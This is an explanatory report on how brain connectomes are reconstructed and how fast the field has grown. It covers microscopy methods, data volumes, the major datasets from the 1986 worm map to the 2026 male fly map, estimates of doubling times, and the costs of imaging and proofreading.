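# Growth in the scale and throughput of connectome reconstruction

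## How brain tissue is turned into a wiring diagram

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses between them. The first, published in 1986, covered a roundworm with 302 neurons. The largest now cover the whole nervous system of a fruit fly and about a cubic millimetre each of mouse and human cortex. Neuroscientists use these maps to work out which circuits could produce a behaviour, and how wiring differs between individuals or changes in disease. A connectome is also one ingredient of whole brain emulation, which *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines as a computer model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mammalian brain synapse by synapse. Judging how soon someone might requires knowing the stages of the work,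 because they run at different speeds and have improved at different rates.

### Why the map needs nanometres

A neuron is a cell that receives signals and passes them on. Its dendrites, which branch out from the cell body, collect most of the incoming signals. Its axon, usually a single, much thinner fibre, carries the outgoing signals and can run the length of the brain or beyond. Where an axon meets another neuron, it may form a synapse. There, the axon releases a chemical transmitter from small packets called vesicles, the transmitter crosses a narrow gap called the synaptic cleft, and receptors on the other neuron respond.

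The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre, nm, is a millionth of a millimetre). Zanichelli and colleagues put the width of the synaptic cleft at 20 to 30 nm, and *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* gives 10 to 20 nm for the fly. An ordinary light microscope cannot separate features closer than about 250 nm in the plane of the image or 550 nm in depth, so a bundle of thin axons blurs together. *Advanced Technologies for Local Neural Circuits in the Cerebral Cortex* explains that closeness between two cells is an unreliable guide to whether they form a synapse, and that a firm identification requires seeing the release site on the axon facing a thickened patch of membrane on the other cell. This takes an electron microscope or a way around the resolution limit of light microscopy.

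Connectomics groups typically ask for images whose voxels, the smallest blocks of a three-dimensional image, are 10 to 20 nm on a side. Even at this resolution, gap junctions, which couple neurons electrically, are hard to recover from electron micrographs, as they are only about 2 nm across. The worm map includes about 600 of them, but most of the connections recorded in a connectome are chemical synapses.

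### From tissue to graph

Technicians first fix the tissue by pumping aldehydes through it to hold its structure in place. They then soak it in salts of heavy metals such as osmium, uranium and lead, which make the membranes stand out under an electron beam. Finally, they replace the water with liquid resin and harden the resin into a block. These steps depend on chemicals diffusing inwards, so *Volume electron microscopy* (Peddie, Genoud and colleagues, 2022) recommends samples less than 1 mm thick in at least one dimension, although laboratories have processed a mouse brain intact. *The Mind of a Mouse* (Abbott, Bock and colleagues, 2020), which made the case for mapping a whole mouse brain, listed uniform osmium staining of nearly a cubic centimetre of tissue among the hurdles.

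Next, a diamond knife cuts the block into thin layers, or an ion beam mills its surface away layer by layer. At 45 nm a layer, one millimetre of tissue makes about 22,000 layers, and a lost layer cannot be recovered. In the mouse hippocampus volume of *Connectomic reconstruction from hippocampal CA3 reveals spatially graded mossy fiber inputs*, 39 of 2,048 sections are missing. The largest gap is five consecutive sections, or 225 nm, which is more than four times the width of the thinnest axons. A fibre can change course inside a gap that wide, so whoever is tracing it has to guess where it continues on the other side.

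The microscope records each layer as a mosaic of tiles. Software stitches the tiles together and then aligns the layers into a stack, which is hard because thin sections stretch, fold and shrink. Alignment programs match local features between neighbouring images and warp one to fit the other. Zanichelli and colleagues call misalignment a dominant cause of errors in the automated tracing that follows, though the best methods have cut it to as little as 0.06% of image pairs. The team that mapped the worm did this step, and everything after it, by hand. According to *Large-volume EM and connectomics* (Jékely, 2025), they had tried a room-sized computer with 64 K of memory, found it too small, and gone back to large glossy prints and coloured pens.

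Segmentation assigns each voxel to a particular cell. Neural networks trained on human-labelled examples now do this. Many predict where the membranes lie, and a second program joins the regions the membranes enclose. There are two kinds of error. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, so some of its synapses end up on an orphaned fragment. A merge error joins two neurons into one and assigns each the other's connections.

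Another network detects synapses by their cluster of vesicles and thickened membrane, and identifies which cell is sending and which is receiving. The result is a graph that lists the neurons and, for each pair, the number of synapses from one to the other.

Errors in the segmentation carry over into the graph, so people then proofread the segmentation, finding and repairing splits and merges in a three-dimensional viewer. For the male fly nervous system in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, proofreaders first attached stray cell bodies to their main fibres, then cut apart the major false merges. The paper also distinguishes a finished connectome from a draft, in which software has segmented everything but people have corrected only part. *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026)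 notes that proofreading has become the dominant cost of the whole pipeline, so anyone comparing two datasets should check whether each is finished or a draft.

### Microscopes, and what each gives up

Electron microscopes for this work differ in how they remove and image each layer, and the main tradeoff is between speed and depth resolution. In serial-section transmission microscopy, a knife first cuts the block into sections, then a beam passes through each section and a camera captures the whole field at once. This is fast, but the depth resolution cannot be finer than the section thickness, which is 40 to 45 nm in much recent connectomics, compared with about 4 nm in the plane. A 50 nm axon running parallel to the cut may appear in only one or two sections. A focused-ion-beam scanning microscope images the face of the block. Ions strip off 5 to 20 nm, an electron beam scans the fresh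 surface, and the cycle repeats. *Enhanced FIB-SEM systems for large-volume 3D imaging* reports a resolution below 10 nm in all three directions, which suits automatic tracing well. But the method is slow because a single beam reads one pixel at a time, the ion beam weakens as it crosses the block, and milling destroys the tissue, so it cannot be imaged again. A multi-beam scanning microscope is faster because it scans with 61 or 91 beams in parallel. It usually images sections already cut by a knife, so its depth resolution is again the section thickness, 30 nm at best, but the sections survive and can be imaged again.

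*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) describes one design that cuts tissue into sections 100 nm to 10,000 nm thick, images them with many beams, and mills them with a broad ion beam. Thick sections are much easier to handle than ultrathin ones, and the milling recovers depth resolution.

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve finer detail. Researchers embed a slice in a gel, break down the proteins that would resist stretching, then add water, which makes the gel swell roughly evenly in all directions. At sixteen-fold expansion, a light microscope's 250 nm resolution limit corresponds to about 16 nm in the original tissue. In *Light-microscopy-based dense connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) used this approach for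 dense reconstruction, meaning that they could trace every neuron in a volume rather than a chosen few. Their effective resolution was about 20 nm in the plane but only about 50 nm in depth, which is again the weaker direction. Light microscopy also adds molecular information, because fluorescent labels in the same volume show whether a synapse excites or inhibits and where some of the gap junctions are.

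The drawback of expansion is the size of the specimens. Expanding tissue 16-fold in length increases its volume 4,096-fold, which would turn a mouse brain into about two litres of gel. Collins and colleagues estimate that a human brain expanded 24-fold would be over 3.5 metres long. Specimens this large have to be cut up, and gels can distort or tear. In 2024 there was still no high-throughput pipeline for connectomics by expansion, whereas electron microscopy had already been used to map several whole nervous systems.

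### How big the target brains are

The number of voxels in an image of brain tissue depends on the tissue's volume and the size of each voxel. With cubic voxels 10 nm on a side, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels, 100,000 along each edge. A mouse brain of about 500 mm³ contains 5 × 10¹⁷, and a human brain of about 1,200 cm³ (1.2 million mm³) contains 1.2 × 10²¹. Doubling the voxel's side to 20 nm divides these totals by eight. Real voxels are often not cubes, and one of 4 × 4 × 40 nm has a volume of 640 nm³, compared with 1,000 nm³ for the 10 nm cube, so the same tissue yields about 1.6 times as many voxels.

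| Nervous system | Neurons | Volume (mm³) | Voxels at 10 nm | Voxels at 20 nm | Voxels at 4 × 4 × 40 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | about 0.00005 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁹ | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Adult fly brain | about 140,000 | 0.0175 | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 2.2 × 10¹² | 2.7 × 10¹³ |
| Mouse brain | about 70 million | about 500 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁶ | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Human brain | about 86 billion | about 1,200,000 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.9 × 10²¹ |

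The fly, mouse and human volumes come from Collins and colleagues. The worm volume is a rough inference from Abbott and colleagues, who estimate a ten million-fold increase from worm to mouse.

Brain volume does not grow in proportion to the number of neurons. A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain but nearly 29,000 times the volume, because fly neurons are small and tightly packed. The step from fly to mouse is therefore almost sixty times larger on a trend line in cubic millimetres than on one in neurons. From mouse to human the two measures are much closer, with roughly 1,200 times the neurons and 2,400 times the volume.

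The neuron counts also vary in reliability. Anatomists have identified the worm's 302 neurons one by one, and the fly's 139,255 come from a finished connectome. For the mouse, Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* gives about 70 million and *Connectomes* gives 75 million, a difference too small to matter here. The popular human figure is less certain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four male brains, which supports an average between 73 and 99 billion. A second study, which used the same method on five elderly women, supports 61 to 73 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters for projections, since imaging cost depends on volume, but it carries over into any estimate of proofreading cost per neuron.

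Voxel size is a more serious source of disagreement. Collins and colleagues suggest that cubic voxels up to 18 nm on a side, or blocks up to 13 × 13 × 46 nm, may be good enough for tracing. Imaging a brain at 13 × 13 × 46 nm would take about one-twelfth as many voxels as imaging it at 4 × 4 × 40 nm. Two projections can therefore differ by an order of magnitude because of voxel size alone. Some projects also process their images at a lower resolution than they record them. The hippocampus team recorded at 3 × 3 × 45 nm and segmented at 18 × 18 × 45 nm, which reduced the number of voxels 36-fold. A voxel count means little without the voxel's dimensions and the stage of work at which it was counted.

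### How much data that makes

If each voxel is stored as one byte, enough for 256 shades of grey, an image has as many bytes as voxels. A mouse brain imaged at 4 × 4 × 40 nm then takes up about 0.8 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). Abbott and colleagues give a round figure of one exabyte. *On human nanoscale synaptome* reaches the same figure by scaling up from a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that filled more than 2 petabytes (thousands of terabytes). *Google Research embarks on effort to map a mouse brain* (Januszewski, 2023) describes a plan with a similar ratio of data to volume, 25 petabytes for 10 to 15 mm³ of hippocampus. Collins and colleagues estimate only 85.7 petabytes for the whole mouse brain, mostly because they use 18 nm voxels.

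Januszewski estimates that a human brain would produce up to a zettabyte (a thousand exabytes) of data. Zanichelli and colleagues allow two bytes per voxel, which gives 2.4 zettabytes at 10 nm, while Collins and colleagues get about 0.2 zettabytes at 18 nm. At the 2023 disk price that Collins and colleagues use, $11 a terabyte, storing an exabyte costs $11 million and storing 2.4 zettabytes costs about $26 billion. Raw images of a mouse brain can therefore be stored on an ordinary budget, but storing those of a human brain would be prohibitively expensive.

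Collins and colleagues and Zanichelli and colleagues both cite a 2024 method that compresses electron micrographs 128-fold without noticeably harming the segmentation. At that ratio, the data for a mouse brain would shrink from an exabyte to about 8 petabytes, and the data for a human brain from 2.4 zettabytes to about 19 exabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a human brain in a year would produce about 600 terabits a second, or 5 after compression. Google has demonstrated 13,000 terabits a second within a data centre.

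Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards 1000-fold Electron Microscopy Image Compression for Connectomics*, went further with a network that replaces each square of pixels with one entry from a codebook of 256 patterns. Each byte represents 16 pixels at the mildest setting and 1,024 at the most extreme. The accuracy of cell outlines barely changed between 16-fold and 256-fold compression. A synapse detector trained on images compressed 512-fold scored 93.9%, against 94.1% on the originals. However, the outlining test used single sections and reference labels from another program, so it doesn't show whether a thin axon can still be traced through thousands of compressed layers. Compression did degrade fine texture. In the human samples, similarity to the original (where 1 is identical) fell from 0.98 at 16-fold to 0.46 at 1,024-fold, and the insides of mitochondria lost detail. Yang and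 colleagues suggest storing selected regions at high quality alongside the compressed full dataset. Zanichelli and colleagues would be more cautious with the first whole brains and keep enough raw data to resolve vesicles and organelles, since nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

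## Which reconstructions to count, and how fast they have grown

A reasonable rule for charting connectome growth is to count only dense reconstructions from images that resolve individual synapses. This excludes some very large imaging projects. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a light microscope that scans a whole expanded mouse brain in a day per colour channel. At its sharpest it resolves about 250 nm in the plane and 750 nm in depth, far too coarse to trace thin axons. An X-ray collaboration plans to image an entire human brain at 300 nm, which would show where cells lie and where long fibres run, but not the synapses.

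### Six datasets, from worm to cortex

The series starts with the worm, whose wiring John White and colleagues published in 1986 after about 15 years of work. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the map contains about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons, plus 2,000 junctions with muscles. White's group pieced it together from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male, so it does not describe any single animal.

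Over the next 34 years, other groups densely reconstructed small pieces of retina, cortex and fly brain, or traced selected neurons through larger volumes. The next large step came when Scheffer, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, mapped a large part of one female fly's central brain, which they call the hemibrain. They count about 25,000 neurons, but some are cut off at the edge of the imaged block. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, estimate that only about 20,000 are more or less whole.

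Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped the entire brain of another female fly in the FlyWire project. They used 21 million existing images from the laboratory of the neuroscientist Davi Bock, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (2025), Berg, Beckett and colleagues mapped one male's brain together with its nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, and proofread 166,691 neurons.

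The two largest volumes are pieces of mammalian cortex. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues, 2024) describes the H01 dataset, made from tissue that surgeons had removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) presents the mouse volume of the MICrONS consortium, which had recorded the activity of many of the same neurons while the mouse was alive. *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex* gives the dimensions of the mouse block as 870 × 1,300 × 820 micrometres, which is about 0.93 mm³.

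| Dataset | Data public | Paper published | Volume (mm³) | Neurons contained | Neurons proofread | Synapses | Raw data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 1986 | 1986 | about 0.00005 | 302 | 302 | about 5,000 | printed micrographs |
| Hemibrain | 2020 | 2020 | about 0.013 | about 25,000 | about 25,000 | about 20 million | 26 TB |
| FlyWire | 2018 (images), 2023 (map) | 2024 | 0.0175 (neuropil only) | 139,255 | 139,255 | about 130 million | at least 60 TB |
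| H01 (human) | 2021 | 2024 | 1.05 | about 16,000 | 104 | 150 million | 1.4 PB |
| MICrONS (mouse) | probably 2021 | 2025 | 0.93 | about 120,000 | about 1,700 axons | 523 million | over 1 PB |
| Male fly | 2025 | 2026 | 0.082 | 166,691 | 166,691 | 312 million | about 160 TB |

Some of these entries are calculations. The hemibrain volume assumes voxels 8 nm on a side. The FlyWire data size assumes 0.04 mm³ of tissue at 4 × 4 × 40 nm and one byte per voxel. The true figure will be higher because the images also include blank resin and overlapping edges.

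This history also includes two animals whose reconstructions set no record for size. In *The connectome of an insect brain*, Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023) mapped the brain of a fly larva, which has about 3,000 neurons and half a million synapses. The larval zebrafish, with about 100,000 neurons, would be the first vertebrate with a complete brain connectome. Several groups have imaged its whole brain, and software has segmented at least one of these datasets, but in September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues reported that proofreading was still under way.

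### Volume against proofread neurons

The largest reconstructions by volume are of cortex, but fly reconstructions have the most proofread neurons. The cortex dataset H01 has almost 13 times the volume of the male fly dataset, which has about 1,600 times as many proofread neurons.

Software has segmented all of each cortical volume, but people have corrected only a small part of it. By January 2025 proofreaders had cleaned just over 1,700 axons in MICrONS, equivalent to 1.4% of its neurons. This is a count of axons, though people sometimes quote it as finished neurons. Google's *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* already gave the H01 figure of 104 when it announced the data in 2021. Proofreading has continued since, so the current total is presumably higher, but it would have to be more than a hundred times higher to cover all 16,000 neurons.

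Volume is a fair guide to progress in cutting, staining and imaging, and in the computing needed to segment the images, but it doesn't show much about whether anyone can read a circuit off the map, which may still be full of split and merge errors. The number of proofread neurons is a better measure of progress toward usable wiring diagrams, and therefore toward emulation. But a fly neuron takes less work to finish than a mouse neuron (the next section gives the time per neuron), so equal counts from the two species don't represent equal work.

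Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, from September 2026, describes the male fly map as the largest brain map to date. It is the largest by proofread neurons and by neurons contained (166,691, against about 120,000 in MICrONS), but not by volume, raw data or synapses. Even the lead in neurons depends on including the nerve cord, which holds about 33,000 of them. The male's brain alone has roughly as many neurons as FlyWire's, so most of the increase between the two maps came from covering more of the nervous system. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* makes the narrower claim that the map is the first finished connectome of an entire male fly central nervous system, which needs no such qualification.

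Neuron counts also need care. Headlines about H01 usually give 57,000 cells, but that figure includes glia, the brain's supporting cells, which ScienceAlert noted outnumber neurons two to one in the sample. Plotting 57,000 next to the fly counts would overstate H01's neuron count about 3.5-fold. For MICrONS, *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* gives about 60,000, but this covers only excitatory neurons.

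A "finished" reconstruction is also more complete in its neurons than in their connections. In the male fly, only 40.1% of the detected connections have a proofread neuron on both sides. In FlyWire the share is about 42% (54.5 million of 130 million). Most of the remaining connections involve small twigs that nobody has attached to a cell.

Reported volumes are not fully comparable because they can cover different material. FlyWire's 0.0175 mm³ is the volume of neuropil, the tissue made up of fibres and synapses, and excludes the surrounding cell bodies. The male fly's 0.082 mm³ covers everything in the image, including material outside the nervous system. These figures give a 4.7-fold increase between 2024 and 2026. Zanichelli and colleagues put the tissue volume at about 0.04 mm³ for a fly brain and 0.054 mm³ for the male's brain and nerve cord, an increase of only about a third. Using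 0.04 mm³ for the fly brain also makes a mouse brain about 12,500 times as large, rather than 29,000 times.

Synapse totals are an even worse measure of growth. The male fly has 1.2 times as many neurons as FlyWire but 2.4 times as many recorded synapses. A nerve cord could hardly account for all of that difference, much of which probably comes from the male's finer depth resolution and a different detection program. The total also depends on how synapses are defined, because one release site in a fly usually faces several receiving cells. Berg and colleagues detected 46 million release sites and 312 million receiving sites, and either number could be reported as the synapse count. The total can change even for the same piece of tissue, as it did for H01, which went from 130 million synapses in 2021 to 150 million in 2024.

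A table in Zanichelli and colleagues' report wrongly gives the H01 sample as 0.000001% of the human brain. One cubic millimetre out of 1.2 million is about 0.00008%, and the report's own text gives 0.00007%, which is consistent with normal variation in brain size. If 0.000001% were correct, a human brain would have a volume of 100 litres. Somebody probably printed a fraction as a percentage. Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped in Spectacular Detail* calls the sample one-millionth of a brain, which is 0.000001 as a fraction and 0.0001% as a percentage. Anyone who scales up from the misprinted figure will overestimate the remaining work about 80-fold.

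### Release dates, and a plateau in volume

Connectomics groups often release their data years before the main paper appears. H01 went online in June 2021, and its paper appeared in *Science* in 2024. The MICrONS data were probably also public in 2021, four years before the paper in *Nature*, though that release date is less certain than H01's. The male fly map came out as a preprint in October 2025 and in *Cell* in September 2026.

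FlyWire is harder to date because its images, first map and final map came out separately. The images date from 2018. The preprint of *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* gave about 130,000 neurons in 2023, and the published paper gave 139,255. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* explains the difference. An earlier snapshot held 127,978 neurons. Its central brain was finished, but its optic lobes were only about 80% complete, and most of the missing cells were photoreceptors. A chart should therefore take the count and the date from the same version.

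The growth curve for volume depends on whether reconstructions are dated by publication or by release. By publication date, the record rises from 0.013 mm³ in 2020 to about 1 mm³ in 2024, and a second volume of similar size follows in 2025. By release date, the whole rise happens between 2020 and 2021, and the record then stays at 1.05 mm³ for five years. This plateau does not depend on the uncertain MICrONS date, because H01 is slightly larger and its date is secure.

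Release dates are better for measuring what the technology can do, since the imaging and segmentation must have been complete by then. Publication dates are somewhat better for counting proofread neurons, because proofreading often continues after the first release. A single series should not mix the two.

The plateau will most likely end with a reconstruction of about 10 mm³ of mouse brain, or 2 to 3% of the whole. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began BRAIN CONNECTS, a five-year, $150 million programme of 11 projects, at least two of which aimed at this size. A Harvard-led group with $33 million chose the hippocampus. A group led by the Allen Institute in Seattle received about $6.1 million for its first year to image up to 10 mm³ along a loop connecting the cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus.

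Both were still in progress when Zanichelli and colleagues described them in September 2025. Changes in the agency's funding priorities had apparently affected the Harvard project earlier that year, though the technical work seemed to be continuing without the agency's support. A year later Google Research, a partner in that project, still described its mouse work as ongoing. No dense reconstruction larger than H01 is known to have come out by December 2026, but a partial release of images could easily have attracted little notice.

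### How fast the record has doubled

If a quantity grows exponentially from N₁ to N₂ over t years, its doubling time is t divided by the number of doublings, log₂(N₂/N₁). The number of neurons reconstructed rose 552-fold from the worm's 302 in 1986 to the male fly's 166,691 in 2026, which is 9.1 doublings in 40 years, or a doubling time of 4.4 years. Other pairs from the same series, all dated by publication, give very different doubling times.

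| Start | End | Years | Increase in proofread neurons | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | Male fly, 2026 | 40 | 552-fold | 4.4 |
| Worm, 1986 | Hemibrain, 2020 | 34 | 83-fold | 5.3 |
| Hemibrain, 2020 | FlyWire, 2024 | 4 | 5.6-fold | 1.6 |
| Hemibrain, 2020 | Male fly, 2026 | 6 | 6.7-fold | 2.2 |
| FlyWire, 2024 | Male fly, 2026 | 2 | 1.2-fold | 7.7 |

The 1.6-year figure is the most likely to mislead. It compares part of a brain with a whole one, and Bock's group had released the FlyWire images two years before the hemibrain paper appeared, so it measures how quickly segmentation and proofreading caught up with existing images. It is also sensitive to small choices. Counting only the hemibrain's 20,000 whole neurons shortens it to 1.4 years, and using the 2023 snapshot of FlyWire with the original 25,000 shortens it to 1.3 years.

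Restricting the series to whole brains makes the problem worse. The series then runs from the worm to the fly larva in March 2023 and to FlyWire in October 2024, with a doubling time of about 11 years over the first interval and between three and four months over the second. Methods did not improve at that second rate. The interval looks so fast because adult flies have far more neurons than larvae and two groups happened to finish within 19 months of each other.

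The doubling time from a fitted line depends heavily on whether the worm is included. A least-squares fit to the logarithms of the four record counts (worm, hemibrain, FlyWire and male fly) gives 4.5 years, but leaving out the worm gives 2.1. The worm map is so much earlier than the others that it largely sets the slope, while the fit without it uses only three maps of one species. A fair estimate of the doubling time for proofread neurons is roughly two to four and a half years, and the data can't support a much narrower range.

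Volume fits an exponential even less well. From the worm to H01's release in 2021, it doubled about every 2.4 years, although the worm's volume is only a rough estimate. It has not grown since. Using publication dates, and measuring only from the hemibrain in 2020 to H01 in 2024, would give a doubling time of under eight months. If a 10 mm³ volume came out in 2028, when BRAIN CONNECTS is due to end, the doubling time since 2021 would be about 2.2 years, close to the long-run rate, but a delay of a few years in that one project would lengthen it considerably.

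A series of record sizes misses some growth, because groups can also use extra throughput to reconstruct more animals instead of bigger ones. In *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the brains of eight worms at different ages and found that about 43% of the connections between cells varied from one genetically identical animal to another. None of the eight would appear on a chart of the largest connectomes, but they show a large gain in speed over the first worm map, which took more than a decade. The Transmitter reports that Bock does not plan another "Mount Everest" after FlyWire and is instead building a pipeline for smaller, comparative projects that other researchers request.

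## How fast imaging, segmentation and proofreading run

Proofreading is the slowest stage of connectome reconstruction, particularly in mammals. It still depends on trained people, whereas microscopes and computers can run day and night, and a group with enough money can buy more of them. *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) calls proofreading the rate-limiting step in connectomics at synaptic resolution. Software released since 2025 may have made it far faster, but the best evidence for this comes from one team and one volume of mouse cortex.

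### Imaging: burst rates and effective rates

A microscope's burst rate is the speed at which it records voxels while scanning. The fastest multi-beam scanning microscopes have 91 beams, each reading about 40 million voxels a second, for a total of about 3.6 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues put the effective imaging rate, which accounts for downtime and sample changes, at 100 to 200 million voxels a second. A projection that uses the burst rate therefore overstates imaging speed by a factor of 18 to 36.

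*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) collects rough figures for competing methods, many supplied by scientists who use the instruments. Two of the methods are newer forms of electron microscopy. Beam-deflection transmission microscopy steers the beam across neighbouring patches of a section, so the stage moves less often. Photoemission microscopy shines ultraviolet light on a stained section and forms an image from the electrons the light knocks out. The table below converts their hourly rates to voxels per second.

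| Method | Voxels per second | Voxels per dollar | Instrument price | Source of contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-beam scanning (2018) | about 3 million | 10⁸ | $0.5 million | heavy metals |
| Multi-beam scanning (2025) | about 28 million | 10⁹ | $10 million | heavy metals |
| Beam-deflection transmission (2024) | about 220 million | 6.5 × 10⁹ | $0.5 million | heavy metals |
| Photoemission (2024) | about 1.9 billion | 2 × 10¹⁰ | $2 million | heavy metals |
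| Expansion with confocal microscope (2015) | about 28 million | 10⁹ | $0.5 million | dyes or antibodies |
| Expansion with light-sheet microscope (2024) | about 2.8 billion | 10¹¹ | $0.5 million | dyes or antibodies |

Kording and colleagues claim only order-of-magnitude accuracy, and the entries in the multi-beam row are inconsistent. The listed throughput of 28 million voxels a second is about four to seven times lower than Zanichelli and colleagues' effective rate of 100 to 200 million. At the listed running cost of $575 an hour, it would yield about 170 million voxels per dollar, but the table gives a billion. The effective rate would yield between 0.6 and 1.3 billion, so the throughput entry is probably too low. Running costs are also uncertain, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate $1,000 to $5,000 an hour for an advanced electron microscope.

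Beam deflection is about as fast as multi-beam microscopes are at their effective rate, and the instrument costs a twentieth as much. Photoemission appears 10 to 20 times faster, but it's unclear how much downtime its figure includes, which can make a large difference, as it does for multi-beam microscopes.

The light-sheet microscope is the fastest and cheapest in the table, but its images of expanded mouse brain are too coarse for tracing thin axons. Dense reconstruction also needs a stain that shows every cell, as heavy metals do, rather than antibodies, which label particular proteins.

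Measuring speed in voxels per second can also make a method with large voxels look slower than it is. LICONN, the expansion method that Tavakoli and colleagues used for dense reconstruction, is missing from the table. Zanichelli and colleagues give its rate as about 17 million voxels a second, 6 to 12 times slower than a multi-beam microscope. But a LICONN voxel measures 9.7 × 9.7 × 25.9 nm, nearly four times the volume of a 4 × 4 × 40 nm voxel. In tissue volume, LICONN covers about 41 cubic micrometres (µm³) a second, against 64 to 128 µm³ for the multi-beam microscope, which makes it 1.5 to 3 times slower. This comparison somewhat favours LICONN, because its rate comes from a single 6.5-hour run that imaged about 0.001 mm³. But that run used an ordinary confocal microscope, and faster optics could raise the rate without changing how the tissue is prepared.

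Kording and colleagues plot their figures as rapid exponential growth in imaging efficiency, but note that the type of data differs between studies. From the first expansion row to the last, voxels per dollar rose 100-fold in nine years, doubling about every 16 months. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of three, the doubling time could be anywhere from 11 months to 2.6 years. The citation in the fastest row is also to a paper on a different expansion technique from the one named there. The table is good evidence that imaging has become much cheaper, but a poor basis for estimating a growth rate.

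### Segmentation: how software follows a cell

Most large reconstructions have used one of two kinds of neural network for segmentation. One kind, the flood-filling network, traces one cell at a time. The software picks a starting voxel inside a cell and gives the network a small block of the image around it, together with a map of the voxels already assigned to that cell. The network updates the map. Wherever the map reaches the edge of the block with high confidence, the software moves the block in that direction and runs the network again. When there are no more positions to move to, it marks the cell's voxels as taken and starts on another cell. The map records how much of the cell has been traced, which helps the network continue through a stretch where the image is faint. Google's *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude* (2018) announced that the code was open to other groups.

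A boundary-predicting network looks at all the cells at once. Mohinta, Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues (2026), in *Catena*, describe a typical version:

1. For each voxel, the network estimates how likely it is to belong to the same cell as its neighbours. This estimate is called an affinity.
2. The software finds the points deepest inside the regions of high affinity and uses them as seeds.
3. It grows each seed outwards until it meets another. This deliberately cuts the neurons into too many pieces.
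4. It lists which pieces touch, then joins them in order, starting with the pair that has the highest affinity.
5. It stops at a threshold that the developers have tuned on labelled data.

The threshold sets the balance between two kinds of error, since the software leaves more splits if it stops joining pieces early and creates more merges if it continues too long. *Petascale neural circuit reconstruction* describes a pipeline of this type for mouse visual cortex, with extra rules based on the size of each piece and whether it looks like axon, dendrite or cell body.

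Flood-filling takes a lot of computing because the network has to process overlapping blocks again for each cell. Mohinta and colleagues report that a boundary network which also predicts the local shape of each cell is about as accurate and roughly 100 times faster. With either method, segmentation mostly requires computing power. Segmenting H01 took thousands of Google's specialised chips, but a group can split a volume into blocks and process them in parallel, so long delays usually come from correcting the errors segmentation leaves behind rather than from segmentation itself.

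Even very rare errors add up because axons are so long. An axon that runs for 1 mm through sections 20 nm thick crosses 50,000 of them. If the software has a chance p of making a mistake at each section, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of following the axon correctly through n sections is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−pn). For this axon, the chance is about 61% at an error rate of 1 in 100,000, below 1% at 1 in 10,000, and 95% at 1 in a million. Making the axon ten times longer has the same effect as making the error rate ten times higher, so a 10 mm axon at 1 in 100,000 also has less than a 1% chance. In practice, errors cluster where sections are missing or damaged, so more axons have no errors than the formula predicts, and the others have several each.

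### Proofreading: hours per neuron

Published times per neuron range from under an hour to about 40 hours, but they don't all cover the same work.

| Reconstruction | Time per neuron | Work covered |
|---|---|---|
| Early fly tracing (2018) | about 11 hours | tracing by hand from the images |
| FlyWire | roughly 20 to 45 minutes | correcting an automatic segmentation |
| H01 (human) | over 3.5 hours | expert correction of the errors left by software |
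| MICrONS (mouse) | about 40 hours | the local axon of one pyramidal cell |

The FlyWire entry, 17 to 43 minutes of proofreading per neuron, is calculated from the estimate in *Probe-EM* (2026) that proofreading a fly brain takes tens of person-years. The calculation assumes 20 to 50 years of 2,000 hours each, divided by 139,255 neurons. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of edits at about three million, or 22 per neuron.

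The two fly figures are the fairest comparison in the table because both come from the same images. The drop from 11 hours to under one reflects better software, but it probably overstates the gain a little because FlyWire includes tens of thousands of small visual neurons, which are quicker to finish.

The other two rows don't show that human neurons are easier to trace than mouse neurons. H01 is a slab only 170 µm thick, so much of each axon lies outside it and nobody has to trace it. The MICrONS figure is for pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, whose fine, branching axons are among the hardest structures to follow. It is also one expert's estimate, given privately to Zanichelli and colleagues. The same expert reported a five-fold improvement for pyramidal axons in a newer mouse hippocampus dataset, which would cut 40 hours to about eight if it carried over to cortex.

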